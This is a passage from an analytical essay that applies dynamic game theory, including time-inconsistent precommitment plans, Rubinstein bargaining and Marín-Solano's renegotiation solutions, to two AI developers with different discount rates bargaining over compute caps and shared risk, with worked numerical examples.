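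Karp (2012) explains why in *Provision of a Public Good with Altruistic Overlapping Generations and Many Tribes*. Whether a player wants to keep the stock at its current level depends on how it thinks its rivals would respond if it changed that level, and the equilibrium conditions allow different beliefs. Developers will be less careful if they expect their rivals to cut back as risk rises than if they expect their rivals to give up on restraint.

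Some of these beliefs produce surprisingly good outcomes without any binding agreement. In one of Jaakkola and Wagener's equilibria, countries emit carbon at a high rate until the stock reaches about 0.6 trillion tonnes, then all cut their emissions sharply to hold it there. If anyone pushes the stock above that level, every country's rule is to emit more, and the stock drifts towards 3.7 trillion tonnes. This prospect is enough to deter each country from exceeding the lower level.

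In Jaakkola and Wagener's calibration with five major powers, the linear equilibrium, which earlier work mostly used, achieves a little over half of what full cooperation would gain over ignoring climate damage, while the best equilibria achieve 80% to 100%. They conclude that climate talks may be more about choosing a good equilibrium than dividing a small surplus. Karp is more cautious about how far reactions between countries can help. In *Provision of a Public Good with Multiple Dynasties* (2017), he finds that one country's climate investment may encourage others to invest, which reduces the incentive to free ride but does not remove it.

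A breakdown could also be worse than the linear equilibrium. Jaakkola and Wagener describe traps in which every country emits heavily because no single country could bring the stock down even by stopping entirely. The same problem could arise in AI if there are many developers of similar size.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to a patient and an impatient developer, because Jaakkola and Wagener work out only equilibria in which identical players follow identical rules. They leave other equilibria to future research. The shape of the payoffs also matters. According to Cai and colleagues, Franz Wirl showed in 2007 that better equilibria of this sort require the elasticity of marginal utility to increase, meaning that each further 1% of emissions must reduce the value of an extra unit by a growing percentage. The running example's logarithm doesn't meet this condition, because that percentage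 is constant.

The constant amounts therefore seem the best default for the threat point. In *Selection of a Markov perfect Nash equilibrium*, De Frutos and Martín-Herrán support a similar choice in a pollution game with two identical countries. They ask which equilibrium the countries would play if each had to choose its initial emissions without consulting the other. If the stock starts below a certain threshold, the countries play a piecewise linear equilibrium, which gives both the lowest payoff of any symmetric equilibrium. Above the threshold, they play the equilibrium whose long-run stock is closest to the cooperative one.

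Two developers whose talks collapse after months might still come away with a shared idea of how much risk is too much. If both expect this, they have less to gain from a formal agreement, and each will concede less to get one.

Without an agreement, how predictable the level of jointly funded safety work is may depend on whether developers can take their contributions back. *The Free Rider Problem* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2012) studies contributions to a durable public good. The good can settle at any of a continuous range of levels if players can withdraw what they have put in, but if they cannot, the more slowly the good wears out, the closer that range comes to a single level. Published safety research is close to the case without withdrawal, because nobody can unpublish it, although it may become outdated. A shared pool of computers that each developer could reclaim is closer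 to the case with withdrawal.

Even if only one equilibrium is possible, the developers may disagree about what it is. Suppose the patient developer thinks its rival discounts at 15% a year, when the true rate is 25%. It then expects the rival to use 0.20 units without a deal, when the rival would actually use 0.30. A 31% cut would cap the rival at 0.207, which the patient developer sees as no restraint, so it turns down an agreement that would have been worth 0.87 a year to it. The impatient developer can insist that it would otherwise use 0.30, but a more patient company that wanted better terms would make the same claim.

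## Why a joint plan stops suiting one of the parties

An agreement can leave both developers better off than they would be at the threat point. One candidate is the precommitment plan, which is the best plan as judged on the day of signing, assuming nobody can ever revise it. It gives the impatient developer most of the compute in the early years, which it cares about most, and gives the patient developer most of it later. Both stand to gain from this exchange when they sign. But the impatient developer receives its benefits first, and within four years it would rather have no deal than see the plan through.

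### The plan that is best at signing

Suppose the developers maximize a weighted sum of their payoffs, λ₁J₁ + λ₂J₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ describe how much each of them counts in the deal. Developer i discounts a payoff at date t by e^(−ρᵢt), so that payoff enters the sum with the weight λᵢe^(−ρᵢt). Only the ratio of the two weights affects the plan. If w is the impatient developer's weight divided by the patient developer's, then

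w(t) = w(0) × e^(−(ρ₂ − ρ₁)t) = w(0) × e^(−0.2t)

The impatient developer's relative weight therefore falls continuously at 20% a year, although neither developer's preferences have changed.

One more unit of compute at date t adds 1/Eᵢ to developer i's revenue. It also adds a unit of risk, which costs the patient developer 10 and the impatient one 10/3. If the patient developer's weight is 1 and the impatient developer's is w, the combined cost is 10 + 10w/3. The best plan sets the weighted benefit of each developer's compute equal to that cost:

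1/E₁ = 10 + 10w/3 and w/E₂ = 10 + 10w/3

Solving for compute gives

E₁ = 0.3/(3 + w) and E₂ = 0.3w/(3 + w)

These formulas and the figures below are calculations for the running example, not published results.

The next step is to compare the plan with no deal, under which the developers use 0.10 and 0.30. The impatient developer's revenue changes by log E₂ − log 0.30, which is ln(w/(3 + w)). Total compute falls from 0.40 to 0.3(1 + w)/(3 + w), a reduction of 0.1 + 0.6/(3 + w), and each unit of that reduction is worth 10/3 to the impatient developer. Its yearly gain at ratio w is therefore

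g₂(w) = ln(w/(3 + w)) + 2/(3 + w) + 1/3

The same steps give the patient developer's yearly gain, except that each unit of avoided risk is worth 10 to it:

g₁(w) = ln(3/(3 + w)) + 6/(3 + w) + 1

Both formulas take all the later harm from a year's compute, discount it back to that year, and count it against that compute. Suppose the developers start with a ratio of 20 to 1 in the impatient developer's favor.

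| Year | w | Patient developer's compute | Impatient developer's compute | Patient developer's yearly gain | Impatient developer's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.013 | 0.261 | −0.78 | 0.28 |
| 3.8 | 9.4 | 0.024 | 0.227 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.053 | 0.142 | 1.41 | −0.06 |
| 15 | 1.0 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 2.21 | −0.56 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.098 | 0.005 | 2.95 | −3.13 |

The patient developer starts by nearly shutting down, and for about three and a half years it does worse than it would without a deal. It accepts this because the later years more than make up for it. Valued at signing, its gain over the whole plan equals a steady 1.67 a year. The impatient developer's gain equals a steady 0.16 a year, because its 25% discount rate gives little weight to the heavy losses after year 15.

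### The date when the plan breaks down

At any later date, the impatient developer can ask what the rest of the plan is worth to it compared with ending the deal now. If the ratio has fallen to w, the answer is

V₂ − W₂ = ∫ e^(−0.25s) g₂(we^(−0.2s)) ds, over all future years s

At signing, with w = 20, this comes to 0.63. It reaches zero when w is about 9.4, which takes ln(20/9.4)/0.2, or about 3.8 years, because w falls at 20% a year. From then on, the impatient developer is better off leaving than keeping its promises to the end. The plan is therefore not time-consistent, even though there has been no accident and both developers fully understood the terms when they signed.

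At 3.8 years the impatient developer still gains 0.22 a year from the plan, but it wants to leave because of what comes later. If it can leave whenever it likes, it does even better by staying until its yearly gain turns negative, about nine years after signing, when w is about 3.3. The breakdown date of 3.8 years is therefore the point at which the impatient developer can truthfully say that the deal as written is worse for it than no deal, and demand new terms, though it may not leave then.

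If its rival leaves after 3.8 years, the patient developer receives almost nothing for its sacrifice and ends up worse off than if it had never signed. If its rival stays for nine years, the patient developer gains the equivalent of 0.06 a year over its whole future, compared with the 1.67 it expected. A patient developer that foresees this has little reason to accept the plan.

Raising the starting ratio, w(0), delays the breakdown but can't prevent it. Because w falls exponentially, doubling w(0) adds only three and a half years. The patient developer would also refuse a starting ratio above roughly 200, since it would give up more early on than it would gain later. So no precommitment plan that both developers would sign can last much more than 15 years before the impatient one prefers no deal.

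The developers can't return to the original ratio each time it falls, either. If they held w at 20 forever, the patient developer would lose 0.78 every year, and it agreed to 20 to 1 only because the ratio was going to fall.

### Two reasons to abandon a plan

In the breakdown after 3.8 years, one member wants to leave. *Time-Consistent Equilibria in Common Access Resource Games with Asymmetric Players* (De-Paz, Marín-Solano and Navas, 2013) studies a group that as a whole wants to revise its plan. It assumes that all the players keep cooperating at every moment but can't bind their future selves to today's plan.

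Their simplest model has two players who share a resource that doesn't grow back, such as an oil field. Each player's payoff is the logarithm of what it extracts, and the two payoffs count equally. Under their formula for the precommitment plan, with discount rates of 5% and 25% and no final date, each player starts by extracting about 4.2% of the original stock a year. The patient player's extraction then falls by 5% a year and the impatient player's by 25%. By year ten, the patient player is extracting more than seven times as much as its partner, and it eventually gets 83% of the resource.

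If the players reconsider in year ten, the plan that maximizes the sum of their payoffs from then on starts with equal extraction again. If they keep reconsidering, they will always extract equal amounts, and each will end up with half of the resource. The patient player loses a large part of what it would have received under the original plan, even though nobody leaves the agreement.

De-Paz and colleagues mention an easy solution for this model. If the players can irreversibly divide the stock at the start, each can use its share at its own pace, and they have no joint plan left to revise. Two AI developers can't divide accumulated risk this way, because each bears all of it.

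### Why a compromise discount rate does not work

If the developers used one constant rate between 5% and 25% for every joint decision, their plan would not change with the date, but they would sometimes have to reject proposals that both want.

Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that this conflict is unavoidable under fairly weak conditions. They assume that each member of a group discounts at its own constant rate, and that all members evaluate the same stream of outcomes over more than two periods. They also assume that the group ranks streams with a smooth utility function and prefers one stream to another whenever every member does. If the group's ranking is also time-consistent in their sense, its discount factor must equal that of one member. When all members have different discount factors, that member is a dictator, meaning that the group's ranking reflects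 only that member's preferences.

Their proof constructs streams on which everyone agrees but the compromise rate gives the opposite answer. Suppose that under one package, each of the two developers gains 1 today, loses 10 in ten years and gains 16 in twenty years. The patient developer values it at 0.82, mainly because of the distant gain, and the impatient developer values it at 0.29 because of the immediate one. At a compromise rate of 15%, the package is worth −0.43, because that rate heavily discounts the gain in year twenty but still gives substantial weight to the loss in year ten.

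If the group adds up its members' discounted payoffs instead of choosing a single discount rate, it respects unanimity but becomes present-biased, meaning that it is less patient about immediate choices than about distant ones. Jackson and Yariv illustrate this with two people, Constantine and Patience, who weight a payoff one day ahead by 0.5 and 0.8. They can each have 10 units of utility today or 15 tomorrow. Taking the 10 is worth 20 to the pair, while waiting is worth 15 × 1.3 = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are moved back by a day, the earlier one is worth 13 and the later one 13.35, so they plan to wait, but when the day arrives they will switch to the earlier option.

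When two developers share a harm, adding up their payoffs with equal weights produces a joint discount rate that depends on how far away the harm is. De-Paz and colleagues show that this rate is an average of the developers' individual rates, with each developer's weight shrinking with delay at that developer's own rate. For rates of 5% and 25%, the joint rate is 15% for immediate harm, 10.4% for harm five years ahead and 7.4% for harm ten years ahead, and it approaches 5% for the distant future. As a result, the two developers can sincerely plan to be careful in ten years' time, then want to put it off again when that time comes.

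Voting does not guarantee a stable plan when there are three or more developers. Jackson and Yariv show that if no majority shares the same discount factor, majority rule can produce cycles, in which a first plan beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. A consortium that voted on its safety schedule could keep overturning its own decisions even if no member changed its views.

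### Weights that change with the date

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency asks for too much. They separate three properties:

- **Time consistency** means that a plan that is best today is still best when tomorrow comes.
- **Time invariance** means that the group ranks future plans in the same way whatever the date.
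- **Stationarity** means that if two plans begin with the same outcome, removing it and moving everything else forward does not change which plan the group prefers today.

Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. A group that takes account of members with different discount rates can't have stationary preferences, so it must give up either time consistency or time invariance. Jackson and Yariv build invariance into their definition and conclude that the group must give up consistency. In a footnote, they acknowledge a different tradition, in which a group is consistent if it never overturns its plans, and they describe the two ideas as similar when a group evaluates plans the same way in each period. Millner and Heal reply that the whole result depends on this condition.

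A group that gives up invariance can be consistent. Millner and Heal show that member i's weight in period τ should then be proportional to its initial weight times βᵢ^τ, where βᵢ is its discount factor. They present this as the only possibility. Ma (2023), in a correction with the same title, gives a counterexample, but the condition is necessary if all the members' discount rates are different, as they are here. In continuous time, these weights are the same as those of the precommitment plan, so a planner that lets w fall from 20 to 9.4 in 3.8 years is consistent.

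Millner and Heal think that such a planner can also be fair. In their example, a planner splits an inherited fortune equally between identical twins. Ada, who is impatient, spends her half quickly, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner with time-invariant preferences treats the sisters as having equal claims on what remains, and so gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to say that Ada has already had her share.

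The impatient developer is in much the same position as Ada. By the time it asks for new terms, it has already had more than 90% of the compute the two developers used, and the patient developer could fairly point this out. But Bertha keeps her money because the law protects her ownership of it, while the patient developer has only its rival's promise of future restraint, which the rival can break. Millner and Heal's argument shows that the two developers could hire a consistent planner, which matters if a government or a court can enforce the plan. The argument gives the impatient developer no reason to stay in the plan if nobody can enforce it.

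Millner and Heal also describe a case in which time invariance is more realistic. A nation finds a large oil deposit, and the citizens alive in each period decide how much to extract. Earlier generations have no vote, so each generation weighs its own members' opinions afresh. Similarly, an AI company may outlast its leaders, and a new chief executive might feel no more bound by the early years of a deal than a new generation does by its grandparents' plans. But the company would have kept the revenue from those years, so its rival would have reason to see the new leaders' request as opportunism.

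Jackson and Yariv asked laboratory subjects to choose on behalf of other people, using tokens of three colors to represent payments on three dates. Each recipient had a different exchange rate between the colors, which stood in for a discount factor. About three quarters of the subjects made present-biased choices, and fewer than 2% were consistent. But Millner and Heal point out that the subjects made only one-off choices. A test of time consistency would pay out the first period of the chosen plan and then ask the subject to choose again. The experiment is strong evidence that people who choose for a mixed group don't have stationary preferences, but it provides little evidence about whether they would go back on a plan.

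### The equal-weight plan

Two developers that can't bind themselves might instead adopt a policy that they won't later want to revise as a group, as long as both still take part in the decision. With the equal-weight plan, they count their payoffs equally at every moment and choose afresh each time, knowing that they will do the same in the future. Marín-Solano derives such a policy by treating the parties at each date as together forming one player in a game against their later selves.

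In the running example this means that w is always 1. The formulas above then give each developer 0.3/4 = 0.075 units of compute, for a total of 0.15 compared with 0.40 without a deal. The patient developer cuts its compute by a quarter and the impatient developer by three quarters. Both cuts reduce the shared risk, but the impatient developer puts a much lower value on the reduction:

- The patient developer loses 0.29 a year in revenue and gains 2.50 from lower risk, for a net gain of 2.21.
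- The impatient developer loses 1.39 a year in revenue and gains 0.83 from lower risk, for a net loss of 0.55.

The precommitment plan suits both developers at first but later stops suiting the impatient one. The equal-weight plan is bad for the impatient developer from the start, so that developer never has a reason to sign it. Papers on these games often call the equal-weight plan "time-consistent", but only in the sense that the group would not revise it.

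It doesn't take a gap as wide as 5% and 25% to cause this. Let r be the impatient developer's ρ + δ divided by the patient developer's. The impatient developer's yearly gain from the equal-weight plan is then

1 + 1/r − 2/(1 + r) − ln(1 + r)

If the two developers are equally patient, r is 1 and each gains 0.31 a year. The impatient developer's gain shrinks as r rises and reaches zero at about 1.41, so it loses whenever its ρ + δ is more than about 41% above the other's. If δ is 0.05 and the patient developer's discount rate is 5%, the impatient developer's ρ + δ can reach 1.41 × 0.10 = 0.141 before it loses, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 9.1%. The discount rates of two ordinary companies with different borrowing costs could easily be further apart than that.

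The limit depends on how quickly risk fades. If people fixed old flaws faster, so that 20% of the risk disappeared each year, the impatient developer could have a discount rate of up to about 15% before the plan made it worse off. This is because less of the harm would fall in the distant future, where the two developers disagree most. The 41% figure assumes two developers that differ only in patience, with logarithmic revenue and linear harm. It was calculated for this example and is not a published threshold.

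The plan's weakness is its equal weights. If the developers kept w between about 3.3 and 10, both would gain every year, so neither would come to prefer no deal. They would still have to bargain over the exact value. Alternatively, they could keep equal weights if the patient developer compensated the impatient one.

### When cooperation leaves the group worse off

Cooperating under an equal-weight plan can hurt the group as a whole, not just one party. In *Group inefficiency in a common property resource game with asymmetric players* (Marín-Solano, 2015), players with different discount rates share a common resource and try to maximize the sum of their payoffs over time, but they can't commit to a plan. The time-consistent solution can then give them a lower total payoff than they would get without cooperating. This is a possibility theorem, so it doesn't mean that such groups usually lose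 by cooperating.

Players who maximize their total payoff can end up with less of it because today's group has to live with the decisions of later groups, which will rank the options differently. Marín-Solano notes that the resulting policy is not Pareto optimal in general, meaning that some other policy could make a player better off without making anyone worse off.

A calculation much simpler than Marín-Solano's model can illustrate how this might happen. Suppose that tomorrow Constantine and Patience will be able to do something together that neither can do alone. Each would gain 10 immediately and lose 15 the day after. Tomorrow, Constantine will value it at 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 and Patience at 10 − 12 = −2. The total is positive, so they will go ahead. Today, however, Constantine values it at 1.25 and Patience at −1.6, a total of −0.35. By today's valuation, the pair would be better off if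 they could not cooperate tomorrow. Two AI developers that pooled their chips for a training run too large for either of them alone could face a similar problem.

The running example doesn't have this problem. Under the equal-weight plan, the patient developer gains 44.2 in present value and the impatient developer loses 2.2, so the total rises by 42. The total would rise for any pair of discount rates if the developers differed in nothing else. But a large total gain is weak evidence that a deal will last, and here only the patient developer gains.

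*Groundwater extraction for irrigation purposes*, by Chukaeva, Frutos Cachorro and Marín Solano, reaches a similarly favorable result by applying a game with unequal discount rates to the Western La Mancha aquifer in Spain. In its numerical results, cooperation always raises both the water level and the farmers' total welfare, although differences in time preference reduce the advantage over non-cooperation. Marín-Solano's warning therefore doesn't apply to every shared resource, and whether it applies to AI depends on payoffs that nobody has measured. To avoid the loss he warns of, he suggests replacing the fixed weights with ones that change with the state of the game through repeated bargaining.

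## Bargaining that can reopen at any moment

Both developers benefit if the ratio of their weights is between about 3.3 and 10 in the impatient developer's favor. The patient developer gets almost all of the benefit at the low end of that range, and the impatient one gets almost all of it at the high end. If either can reopen the deal at any time, they have to settle on a ratio that neither could improve for itself by starting new talks. Which ratio that is depends on what they do while they disagree and how long a breakdown would last.

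### Alternating offers

The standard model of bargaining over time is Ariel Rubinstein's, from 1982. Suppose a joint testing programme would save the two developers $60 million, which they receive only once they agree how to split it. One developer proposes a split. The other either accepts, which ends the talks, or refuses and makes its own proposal a round later. The talks can continue forever, and the only drawback of refusing is the delay. A dollar received one round from now is worth δ₁ dollars today to the patient developer and δ₂ to the impatient one.

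Let x be the share that the patient developer keeps when it makes the offer, and y the share that the impatient developer keeps when it does. Each offers the other just enough to make refusing pointless. The impatient developer could refuse and get y a round later, which is worth δ₂y now, so the patient developer offers δ₂y and keeps the rest. The same reasoning applies the other way round:

x = 1 − δ₂y and y = 1 − δ₁x

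Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

No other division is possible in equilibrium. Suppose several were, and let M be the largest share the patient developer could get as proposer. M can't exceed what is left after giving the impatient developer the smallest share it might accept, and that share is smallest when the patient developer expects to get M the next time it proposes. So M is at most 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁M), which means it can't exceed x. A similar argument shows that the patient developer's smallest share as proposer can't be below x.

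If a round lasts a year, the discount factors are 0.951 and 0.779, and the patient developer gets 85% of the money when it makes the first offer and 81% when its rival does. With monthly rounds, the figures are 83.5% and 83.2%, so it hardly matters who starts. As the length of a round, Δ, approaches zero, 1 − δ₂ approaches ρ₂Δ and 1 − δ₁δ₂ approaches (ρ₁ + ρ₂)Δ. The patient developer's share therefore approaches

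ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂) = 0.25/0.30 = 5/6

The patient developer gets $50 million and the impatient developer gets $10 million, although neither ever has to wait. The Nash formula gives the same split if it raises the patient developer's gain to the power 5/6 and the impatient developer's to the power 1/6. These powers, η₁ and η₂, measure bargaining power, so Rubinstein's model gives a reason to assign more of it to the patient developer.

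Suppose the developers in the running example negotiate permanent caps on compute and go on using 0.10 and 0.30 units while they talk. Each round of delay multiplies developer i's gain from the deal by δᵢ, as it did with the $60 million. By a standard result of bargaining theory, rapid offers then lead to the caps that the Nash formula selects with powers of 5/6 and 1/6. In this example, those caps are 0.043 units for the patient developer and 0.170 for the impatient one, with yearly gains of 1.04 and 0.05. Equal powers would give yearly gains of 0.69 and 0.13. The patient developer therefore gains about 0.35 more a year from being able to wait, though it still ends up with only a fifth of the compute.

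In some games, patience is a disadvantage even when bargaining takes place over time. *Can negotiations prevent fish wars?* (2000) combines Rubinstein's bargaining model with Levhari and Mirman's fishery model. Countries take turns proposing quotas, and each chooses how much to fish until they agree. In the equilibrium the paper examines, they agree immediately on an efficient path of quotas. That equilibrium has no convenient formula, but numerical solutions show that patience is a disadvantage and that small differences in patience lead to very unequal bargains.

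Rubinstein's $60 million is still there after a refusal, but a fishing dispute runs down the stock while the talks continue. This is likely the reason, since the patient country cares more about the later years, when the stock will be smaller. Unmanaged risk works in much the same way, because both developers add to it while they argue. But the running example isn't as sensitive as the fishery to small differences in discount rates. If the developers' rates were 5% and 7%, rapid offers would lead to caps of about 0.050 and 0.061, which is close to an even split.

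Rubinstein's model can also lose its single equilibrium once the parties have choices to make during a dispute. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, show that a negotiation can have several equilibria when the players play a game with each other in every round without an agreement. Houba and Wen (2007), in *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model*, find that when players have different time preferences, even immediate agreement may not be Pareto efficient.

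Delaying an agreement could help both sides. Suppose two parties can agree only on fixed shares of an income of 1 a year, and until they agree, the impatient party takes all of it. Equal shares from today are worth 10 to the patient party, which discounts at 5%, and 2 to the impatient party, which discounts at 25%. If they instead wait a year and then give the impatient party 36%, the patient party's payoff rises to 12.2 and the impatient party's rises very slightly. The delay helps because the impatient party receives all of the first year's income, which an agreement on fixed shares could not give it without also giving it all the later income.

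### Bargaining one period at a time

In Rubinstein's model, an agreement ends the bargaining. In *Recursive Nash bargaining over a productive asset* (Sorger 2006), the parties instead bargain again in every period. They agree only on what each will do in the current period, knowing they will use the same procedure in the next. If they fail to agree, they act independently for one period and then bargain again.

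Applied to the running example, with a period of one year, the procedure works as follows:

1. The developers take as given the caps that they expect to agree on from next year onwards.
2. They work out what each would get if it acted alone this year and those caps applied afterwards.
3. They choose this year's caps to maximize the Nash product of their gains over that outcome.
4. The caps they choose must match the ones they expected in step 1, since next year's problem is identical.

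This is easy to solve in the running example because developer i's gain from a year of cooperation equals its yearly gain gᵢ multiplied by the present value of receiving 1 a year for one year. That multiplier is 0.975 for the patient developer and 0.885 for the impatient one, and neither figure depends on the caps. The same caps therefore maximize g₁ × g₂ whether the period lasts a week, a year or a decade. The developers would also choose these caps if they bargained only once, with equal bargaining power, over permanent caps, which fits Hoof's result on constant strategies.

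### A breakdown that lasts only a moment

*A time consistent dynamic bargaining procedure in differential games with heterogeneous discounting* extends Sorger's idea to continuous time. Since talks can resume immediately after a failure, the period shrinks towards zero, and each side can threaten to act alone only for an instant. The result is the time-consistent dynamic bargaining solution.

Suppose that at date t the developers consider using some pair of amounts for a very short time ε, after which the deal applies. If they disagree, they use their uncooperative amounts for the same short time, and the deal applies afterwards. Developer i's gain from agreeing is then gᵢ × ε, where

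gᵢ = log Eᵢ − log Eᵢ⁰ + (0.40 − E₁ − E₂)/(ρᵢ + 0.05)

and Eᵢ⁰ is the amount it would use during the breakdown. The first two terms are the revenue that it gives up, and the last is the value to it of the reduction in total compute. Marín-Solano proves that Eᵢ⁰ is the same as in the ordinary feedback equilibrium, so it is 0.10 or 0.30 here.

To maximize the product of the gains, the developers must weigh each change in compute by its effect on each gain as a proportion of that gain. A change of 0.01 matters more to the product when it is added to a gain of 0.10 than to one of 0.70. Developer i's weight is therefore ηᵢ/gᵢ. With equal bargaining power, the ratio of the impatient developer's weight to the patient developer's is

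w = g₁/g₂

As in any weighted plan for this example, a ratio w gives the patient developer 0.3/(3 + w) of compute and the impatient one 0.3w/(3 + w). Since g₁ and g₂ also depend on w, the equation has to be solved by trial. At w = 5, the gains are 0.77 and 0.11, so g₁/g₂ is about 6.8 and w is too low. At w = 6, g₁/g₂ is about 3.8, so w is too high. The two sides match at w of about 5.4, which gives compute of 0.036 for the patient developer and 0.192 for the impatient one.

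These figures come from Marín-Solano's general condition for linear-state games, because the version printed for the pollution game seems to contain an error. The printed equation counts only a country's own emissions in its gain and leaves out the other countries' reductions. This can't be what he intended, because a country's uncooperative emissions are already the best choice for it alone, so no country could gain by agreeing under the printed formula.

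### A breakdown that lasts forever

*An agreeable collusive equilibrium in differential games with asymmetric players* (Castañer, Marín Solano and Ribas Marí, 2020) uses a different threat. The parties still bargain afresh at every moment and choose only their current actions, but if they ever fail to agree, they stop cooperating and play the feedback equilibrium from then on. Marín-Solano calls the result the agreeable dynamic bargaining solution.

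Agreement now preserves the whole of the future deal, so what each developer has at stake is Vᵢ − Wᵢ. Suppose the developers change their compute for a short time ε, and the change is worth k₁ × ε to the patient developer and k₂ × ε to the impatient one. The product (V₁ − W₁)(V₂ − W₂) then grows by the proportion

ε × [k₁/(V₁ − W₁) + k₂/(V₂ − W₂)]

The best choice for the moment maximizes this expression, so developer i's weight is 1/(Vᵢ − Wᵢ), or ηᵢ/(Vᵢ − Wᵢ) with unequal bargaining power. This is Marín-Solano's published formula. The developer with less to lose from a final breakdown gets more weight in every decision.

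The formula is circular, because the weights determine the deal and the deal determines how much each party has to lose. Marín-Solano notes that the pollution game has no explicit solution and has to be solved numerically. The running example is simple enough for a few trials. A steady gain of gᵢ a year is worth gᵢ/ρᵢ today, so

w = (g₁/0.05)/(g₂/0.25) = 5g₁/g₂

The only difference from the momentary threat is the factor of 5. The equation holds at a ratio of about 7.7, where the patient developer uses 0.028 units and the impatient one uses 0.216. If cooperation ends, the patient developer loses a present value of 5.9, and the impatient developer loses only 0.76.

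### The outcomes compared

The figures in this table are calculated for the running example, with equal bargaining power in both bargains. They are not published results.

| Arrangement | Patient developer's compute | Impatient developer's compute | Total | Patient developer's yearly gain | Impatient developer's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
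| Bargain under a permanent threat | 0.028 | 0.216 | 0.244 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Bargain under a momentary threat | 0.036 | 0.192 | 0.228 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Equal-weight plan | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.150 | 2.21 | −0.55 |

Both bargains cut total compute by about 40%. The stock of risk would eventually settle at 4.9 under the permanent threat and 4.6 under the momentary one, compared with 8 without a deal and 3 under the equal-weight plan. Bargaining leaves more risk than the equal-weight plan, but it gives the impatient developer a reason to take part.

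The impatient developer uses 75% of the compute without an agreement, 84% in the bargain under a momentary threat and 89% in the bargain under a permanent one. Its share rises because the patient developer cuts its own use much more. The patient developer values avoided risk three times as highly as its rival does but can't pay its rival in money. In return for restraint, it can only offer to restrain itself and let the impatient developer keep most of its compute. Under the momentary threat, the impatient developer gives up 0.44 a year in revenue and gets 0.57 from lower risk, for a net gain of 0.13. In any efficient deal with constant caps, it would need at least 77% of the compute to gain anything.

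The two threats divide the benefit very differently. Among the efficient deals that its rival would accept, the patient developer's best is worth 1.22 a year to it, and the impatient developer's best is worth 0.22. Under the momentary threat, each developer gets a little over half of its best result. Under the permanent threat, the patient developer gets 24% of its best result and the impatient developer gets 85%.

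The impatient developer does better when each side can threaten to end cooperation permanently, because it hardly cares about most of the years that would be lost. The patient developer would lose the equivalent of 20 years' gains, and the impatient one only four. When each side can threaten only a moment without cooperation, both would lose the same moment, so the patient developer's concern for the distant future no longer weakens its bargaining position.

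In Rubinstein's model, by contrast, patience gives a developer more bargaining power. If the patient developer has bargaining power of 5/6 and its rival 1/6, the equation for the permanent threat becomes w = g₁/g₂, which gives the same caps as the momentary threat with equal power. The patient developer's bargaining advantage exactly cancels its disadvantage in having more to lose, and in this model that holds for any two discount rates. The cancellation may not occur in other games, but it shows that one can't tell whom patience favors without knowing both how the parties bargain and what happens if they fail to agree.

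Most real breakdowns last longer than a moment and less than forever. Suppose that after a failure the developers act alone until talks resume, which has a chance of r dt of happening in any short time dt. Developer i's loss from a breakdown is then gᵢ/(ρᵢ + r), and the ratio of the weights becomes

w = (0.25 + r)/(0.05 + r) × g₁/g₂

If breakdowns last a year on average, r is 1 and the yearly gains are 0.64 and 0.14, close to the outcome for a momentary breakdown. If they last five years on average, the gains are 0.53 and 0.16. The impatient developer gets most of the advantage of a permanent threat only if breakdowns are expected to last many years.

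Marcusse (2017) finds a comparable blend in a theory of wages. A buyer and a seller take turns making offers, can renegotiate, and can't commit to future wages. As the time between offers shrinks, the wage approaches a Nash bargain over a weighted mixture of the surplus from trading for an instant and the surplus from the whole relationship. The weights depend on whether delay or a final separation matters more to the parties.

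### Which threat is credible

With a permanent threat, the agreement is agreeable whenever a solution exists, because the weights are meaningful only when each developer's Vᵢ exceeds its Wᵢ. The threat is also an equilibrium.

Both developers would want to abandon the threat as soon as they had to carry it out. A week after the talks collapsed, the patient developer would still be losing 0.29 a year and the impatient one 0.19, and they could stop these losses by resuming talks. The permanent threat is therefore credible only if talks can't reopen, and Marín-Solano notes that new talks after a failure are not unusual in practice. A court ruling that their talks broke antitrust law might stop AI developers from reopening them. But if the developers just fell out, they would probably be talking again within months, so the momentary threat seems a better guide to the terms they would reach.

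The momentary threat is credible because carrying it out takes only a moment and each developer is already playing its best reply. But Marín-Solano warns that the threat doesn't guarantee a time-consistent or agreeable deal in every game. Each bargain leaves the developers better off than a brief breakdown would, while the test for a stable agreement compares it with never cooperating.

A two-year example with invented payoffs shows how a party could pass the first comparison and fail the second. If two developers never cooperated, each would get 10 over the two years. Suppose instead that both expect to strike a bargain in the second year. If they fail to agree in the first, the impatient developer has a reason to add a lot of risk, because the second-year bargain will remove much of it at the patient developer's expense. The patient developer would then get 6 and the impatient one 11. A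 first-year bargain only has to beat those figures, so they might agree on 7 and 12. The patient developer gains by agreeing, but would have been better off if neither side had ever expected to cooperate.

This can't happen in the running example. A developer's yearly gain from avoiding a brief breakdown is gᵢ, and Vᵢ − Wᵢ equals gᵢ/ρᵢ. If one is positive, so is the other, and the level of risk affects neither. The bargain with gains of 0.69 and 0.13 is therefore both time-consistent and agreeable. It also survives bankruptcies and accidents that change only the stock, but a change in a developer's discount rate would lead to new terms.

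### The price of being able to renegotiate

Bargaining at every moment keeps both developers in the deal, but it rules out some trades that would help both. Judged at signing, both do better under the precommitment plan with a starting ratio of 20 to 1 than under the bargain under a momentary threat. The patient developer gets 1.67 a year instead of 0.69, and the impatient one gets 0.16 instead of 0.13. But the plan relies on later cuts that the impatient developer wouldn't make.

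Yeung and Petrosyan, in *On Subgame Consistent Solution for NTU Cooperative Stochastic Dynamic Games*, accept this loss to get an agreement that lasts. They study games in which chance affects the shared stock and players can't transfer payoffs to each other. The players first agree on a principle for dividing the benefit, such as the Nash solution or the same ratio of cooperative to uncooperative payoff for every player. They then work backwards, finding the weights that satisfy the principle in the last period, using the resulting payoffs to find the weights for the period before, and so on to the first.

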